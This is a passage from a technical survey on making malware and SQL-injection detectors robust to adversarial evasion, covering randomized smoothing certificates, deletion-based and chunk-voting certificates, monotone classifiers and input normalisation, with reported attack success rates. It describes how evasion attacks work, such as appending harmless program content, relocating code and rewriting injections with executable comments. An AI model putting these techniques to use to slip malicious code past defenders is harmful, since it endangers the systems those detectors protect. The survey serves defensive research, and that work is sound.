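Attacks on code detectors break two assumptions behind these penalties, that inputs vary continuously and that changes are small. CURE compares the gradient at an image with the gradient about 0.006 away, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Switching a single yes-or-no feature moves an input by 1. A neural network can be perfectly smooth around a malicious query and still give a completely different score to the nearest query that an attacker could actually send. (A linear detector doesn't have this problem because its slope is the same everywhere.)

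A more basic problem is that malware authors need not keep their changes small. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the limit on how much each pixel could change, accuracy fell towards zero for both the gradient penalty and adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner note that each domain needs its own measure of distance, and nobody has one for code that reflects how hard a change is for an attacker to make.

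There is little evidence from discrete inputs such as text. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) mentions a test in which distillation had little or no effect on the robustness of text-processing networks.

The checks on attacks carry over better than the penalties do. If a guided rewriting attack does worse than random rewriting, it is faulty or had too few tries, as happened with WAF-A-MoLE against WAF-Brain in Qu and colleagues' tests. The check that an attack with an unlimited budget reaches 100% success needs more care, because some firewall rules may match every version of an SQL injection that still works. If the success rate levels off below 100%, the tester has to find out whether the search got stuck or the remaining injections contain evidence that no available rewrite can remove.

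## Guaranteed robustness for malware and code detectors

A detector that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. A proof can rule out every attack up to a certain size, and smoothness makes such proofs possible. Researchers have published such guarantees for malware detectors, but only for small changes. One of the best-documented covers changes of about 137 bytes to a typical Windows program, while many real attacks change thousands or millions of bytes. Another approach makes the detector immune to particular kinds of change, such as added content, whatever the size of the change.

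### The margin certificate

Suppose a detector flags an input x when its score g(x) reaches a threshold t, and the score has Lipschitz constant L. A change of size s alters the score by at most L·s, so no change smaller than

R = |g(x) − t| / L

can flip the decision. For a linear detector, R is the exact distance to the boundary, so an attacker who can go slightly further will get through.

L is hard to find for a neural network. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a safe value, but it is often far too high. If each of ten layers can double a change, the product is 1,024, so an input that scores 3 above the threshold gets a certificate of only 0.003, even if the boundary is much further away. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that such bounds tend to be very loose for networks flexible enough to be useful.

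### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier around it, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy.
2. Let the network classify each copy.
3. Return the majority verdict.

If the network would flag a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the majority verdict cannot flip within a distance of

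R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as before. This is a margin certificate too. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) works as a score that reaches zero when the vote is tied, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ for any network whatsoever. Dividing the score by 1/σ gives R.

In the proof, an attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the networks that flag a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even that network flags a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved cloud, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The formula therefore gives a guarantee for the voting classifier, whereas Ford and colleagues used it to estimate how far an ordinary classifier's boundary was from an input.

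Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network flags 9,000 out of 10,000 noisy copies. The true share could be slightly below 90%, so the certificate uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. With the same 99.9% confidence, no attacker can flip the majority with a smaller change, even with full knowledge of the network.

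Larger samples extend the radius very slowly. If all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is about 2.5σ, and if all 100,000 agree, it is only 3.8σ. With 100,000 copies, certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. They correctly classified and certified 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a network with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they managed this for 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44% because of the heavier noise. A radius of 1 covers a change of 8 levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixel values.

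In everyday use, the classifier would take fewer samples and abstain when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote close to a tie while staying within the certified radius. A malware detector would have to treat abstentions as detections, or an attacker could evade it by making it abstain.

### Certificates for edited files

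Gaussian noise doesn't suit programs. Adding 0.1 to a byte gives something that isn't a byte, and inserting a single byte shifts everything after it, which counts as a huge change when files are compared position by position. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another.

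Their method makes copies of a file by deleting each byte with a fixed probability q, and then takes a vote on what remains. Suppose an attacker has replaced r bytes. With probability qʳ, a copy has lost all of them, and it then looks exactly like a copy of the original file with the same positions deleted. The attack can only affect the other copies, so the share of malicious votes falls by at most 1 − qʳ. If that share was μ before the attack, the majority holds as long as

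r ≤ ln(1.5 − μ) / ln q

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

With a deletion rate of q = 99.5% and 90% of the votes for "malicious", the guarantee covers up to 101 edits. A unanimous vote raises the limit to 138, the maximum for any underlying classifier at that rate. Certifying more edits under majority voting requires deleting more of each file.

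They applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Their smaller dataset, Sleipnir2, has about 42,000 training programs and 14,000 test programs from public sources. The larger one, VTFeed, has about 223,000 training programs and 28,000 test programs from the live feed of VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the median certified radius, with the false alarm rate set to 0.5%.

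| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

Surprisingly, a detector can work with half a percent of each file. Huang and colleagues suggest this is possible because the evidence of malice repeats throughout a program, and some of it, such as file size, survives deletion. In their most prominent result, 91% of programs in Sleipnir2 were both correctly classified and certified against 128 edits. The loss of accuracy was much greater on VTFeed, at 12 points for a radius of 68 bytes.

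A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in Sleipnir2, but it isn't negligible compared with hand-written signatures. When Huang and colleagues ran an industry rule set on a sample of VTFeed, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

The radius can be larger for malware if the detector doesn't require a majority of a program's copies to look malicious. When the rule flagged a program if just 5% of its copies looked malicious, the median radius for malware rose from 137 to 578 bytes. Detection hardly changed, because the underlying network was also made stricter about what counts as malicious. The median radius for harmless programs fell from 137 bytes to 10, but this matters little because few people want their own software flagged.

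### How the certified detector did under attack

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks on a version of their detector that deleted 97% of the bytes and had a median certified radius of 22. Two of the attacks edit unused or unimportant parts of the file header and typically change 17 and 58 bytes. These changes are small enough for a certificate to cover, at least at higher deletion rates. But the two attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against the unprotected network, so a guarantee against them adds little protection.

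The more dangerous attacks change far more. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the attack's success rate against the unprotected network, then against the certified detector. The attacker had full access in the first two rows and saw only the detector's scores in the last row.

| Attack | Median change | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves code to a new part of the file | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
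| Overwrites or adds bytes that never run | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| Appends sections of harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100.0% |

Random deletion reduced the attack success rate in four of the six cases, at sizes hundreds of times larger than any that were certified, and raised it in the other two.

Even the 54.1% is too favourable to the detector. When Huang and colleagues took files that this attack had produced against the unprotected network and tested them on the certified detector, 99.6% evaded it. Under the checks in the previous section, an attack aimed directly at a detector should do at least as well as one aimed at another model, so the direct attack must have been weak.

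Appending works because it changes what the copies contain without changing how the malware runs. The certificates imply that a typical Sleipnir2 file is about 250 KB long. After an attacker adds 2 MB from harmless programs, most of the bytes that survive deletion come from those programs, so the vote classifies the file as harmless.

### Voting by chunks

DRSM (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits a file into chunks and uses MalConv to classify each chunk separately, counting each result as a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar method. There are few enough chunks to classify every one, so the result has no sampling error.

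An attacker who alters Δ chunks can switch at most Δ votes from "malicious" to "benign", so the decision holds if the malicious votes lead by more than 2Δ. Suppose a 1 MB file is split into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes, with 80 malicious votes and 20 benign. The lead is 60, so altering 29 chunks can't change the decision. A continuous block of 280,000 bytes overlaps at most 29 chunks, so the guarantee covers changes to a block far larger than 137 bytes.

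The guarantee applies only to changes within one block. If the attacker can scatter changes, altering one byte in each of 30 chunks could be enough to tie the vote. Huang and colleagues object that research on malware evasion rarely assumes an attacker limited to one block, and that many published attacks break this limit.

Appended content leaves the existing chunks unchanged but adds new ones that can all vote "benign". In the example, 60 such chunks, or 600 KB of padding, would tie the vote. The appending attack in the table used over three times as much padding.

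### A certificate computed from features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to a list of 2,381 features of a Windows program, such as byte frequencies, header fields and imported libraries. Giri and colleagues divide the features into groups of about 50. For each program, the detector makes 50 copies of the list. In each copy, it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. A model made of decision trees classifies the copies, and the detector takes the majority verdict. Giri and colleagues then use Cohen and colleagues' formula to calculate a radius from the vote.

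That formula assumes noise on every feature of every copy. Here, most features in most copies get no noise, and Giri and colleagues offer no proof that the formula still holds. An example shows that it can fail. Suppose the underlying model flags a program whenever one particular feature is below 5, and a malicious program has the value 4.99. In 20% of the copies, the feature becomes zero, and the model flags them. In 72%, the feature stays at 4.99, and the model flags those too. In the other 8%, the feature gets noise, and the model flags about half of them. We would therefore expect the model to flag 48 of 50 copies, for which the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. Yet if the feature is raised by just 0.02, to 5.01, the model no longer flags any of the unchanged copies. It flags only 24% of all copies, so the program passes as benign.

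Even a correct proof would apply to lists of features, so it would cover any working program whose features stay within the radius. But with 50 copies and σ = 0.3, the radius can't exceed about 0.3. If one feature is a plain count, such as the number of sections in the file, adding a single section moves the program a distance of 1.

The experiments also don't show whether smoothing protects against adaptive evasion, because Giri and colleagues report no attack guided by the detector's responses. They rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's instructions without changing what it does. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish the two detectors. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also changed the features at random. At the highest level of random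 change, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. This shows good resistance to random changes, though the smoothed detector had trained on changes of this type.

### Why distance is a poor limit for code

A distance-based certificate covers many changes that are useless to an attacker. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, most files within 137 edits of a working program are broken. The certificate also leaves out changes that an attacker can make easily, such as adding 2 MB of padding to a file or a long comment to a database query.

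Random deletion also works poorly on short inputs, because it can't certify many edits without deleting most of the input. To certify five edits by majority vote, the detector has to delete at least 87% of the characters. That leaves about 8 characters of a 60-character SQL injection, too few for any classifier to reliably recognise an attack. Flagging a query when only 5% of its copies look malicious would lower the necessary deletion rate to 55%, but the attacker can still exceed five edits by adding a longer comment.

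### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A monotone detector has a score that can only stay the same or rise when a feature increases:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then g(x) ≤ g(x′)

If a detector's detection score never falls when a feature increases, an attacker who can only increase features can't evade it, no matter how many they change. A linear detector has this property when none of its weights are negative. The attack on Sec-SVM, which inserted code from harmless apps, depended on features with negative weights and would have gained nothing against a detector without them.

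Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic classifier for Windows malware. Most of the work went into choosing the features. They kept a yes-or-no feature only if an attacker could easily change it in at most one direction. An attacker can easily make a program open an extra file, for instance, but the program may need the files it already opens. Microsoft's digital signature, by contrast, is easy to strip from a program but hard for malware authors to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is absent. They dropped internet addresses and most header data, and kept at least part of eight of the 13 feature categories.

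The data covered 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues trained on scans from before a given date and tested on the next 40,000, repeating this for five dates. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with a 1.0% false alarm rate. An ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6% with a 0.9% false alarm rate. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security.

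Much of that loss disappears if a program is treated as suspicious when either the monotone detector or the ordinary one flags it. One such combination caught 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector, which an attacker can't defeat by adding features, caught 56%. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so that malware could still be altered to evade detection.

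The guarantee depends on how well the detector's designers judge which changes are hard for attackers. Incer and colleagues concede that a malware author could probably find another way to do what an imported function does, though it might take some effort. Many of their features also come from running the program in a test environment, and these won't appear if the malware detects the environment and does nothing suspicious there. Incer and colleagues didn't attack their detector, because its design prevents evasion by adding features and they considered other changes too much work for the attacker.

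Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks, including MalConv, in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. After each training step, they set any negative weights to zero. Evidence of harmlessness then affects only the constant b, which determines how much evidence of malice the network needs before it flags a file. They report that evasion by added content fell to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam. They expect ordinary accuracy to fall somewhat on most problems, since the network can no longer use evidence that a file is harmless.

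*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports, however, that later studies evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content. This may be because MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Appended bytes replace some of this padding, so they change the network's existing input rather than only adding to it. Mal2GCN's own detector works on a graph of which functions in a program call each other. In its experiments, inserting harmless code failed as an attack only when both parts of the network had non-negative weights.

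*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection (2018)* applies the same constraint to logs of a running program's behaviour. Each new line in the log can raise the score but never lower it, so later harmless activity can't reverse a detection. Microsoft reports that attackers routinely add clean features to malware, and notes that to evade a monotone model, attackers have to remove malicious features instead.

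Attackers can often easily rewrite a SQL injection to match fewer detection rules. ModSecurity's own scoring is monotone in its rules because all the severities are positive. Yet with all the rules switched on, WAF-A-MoLE cut its detection by more than half on Floris and colleagues' web traffic by rewriting the injections in this way. Adding text can also reduce the number of matches, since a comment in the middle of a suspicious phrase may stop a rule from recognising it.

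### Reducing inputs to a standard form

A detector can also rewrite each input itself before scoring it. Let c be a procedure that turns an input into a standard form, for example by putting keywords in lower case, removing comments and reducing all white space to single spaces. If two queries have the same standard form, then

c(x) = c(x′), and so g(c(x)) = g(c(x′))

The detector gives both inputs the same score, even if one is ten thousand characters longer. This requires no smoothness and no limit on the distance between them. It explains why random capitals and tabs had no effect on Musoke and colleagues' detector.

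The procedure gives no protection when it fails to recognise that two inputs are equivalent. For example, removing comments doesn't help against conditions that are always true, because an attacker can write them in endless ways and the procedure has to recognise each one. This may be why AdvSQLi's success barely fell when Qu and colleagues cleaned up comments and capitals.

Robustness is even harder to guarantee for programs. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work on converting malware to a standard form, and explain why it can't fully stop the attack that moves code around. Attackers can disguise these changes with opaque predicates, conditions that always have the same result but are hard to work out in advance. Resolving them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

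Standardising can also reduce accuracy, because it discards information. A query full of meaningless comments is suspicious, but a detector that removes comments before scoring cannot use them as evidence. The procedure must also read the input exactly as the database will. MySQL, for example, executes the contents of one type of comment. A firewall that deleted every comment could therefore remove the attack before its detector scored the query, while the database received the original.
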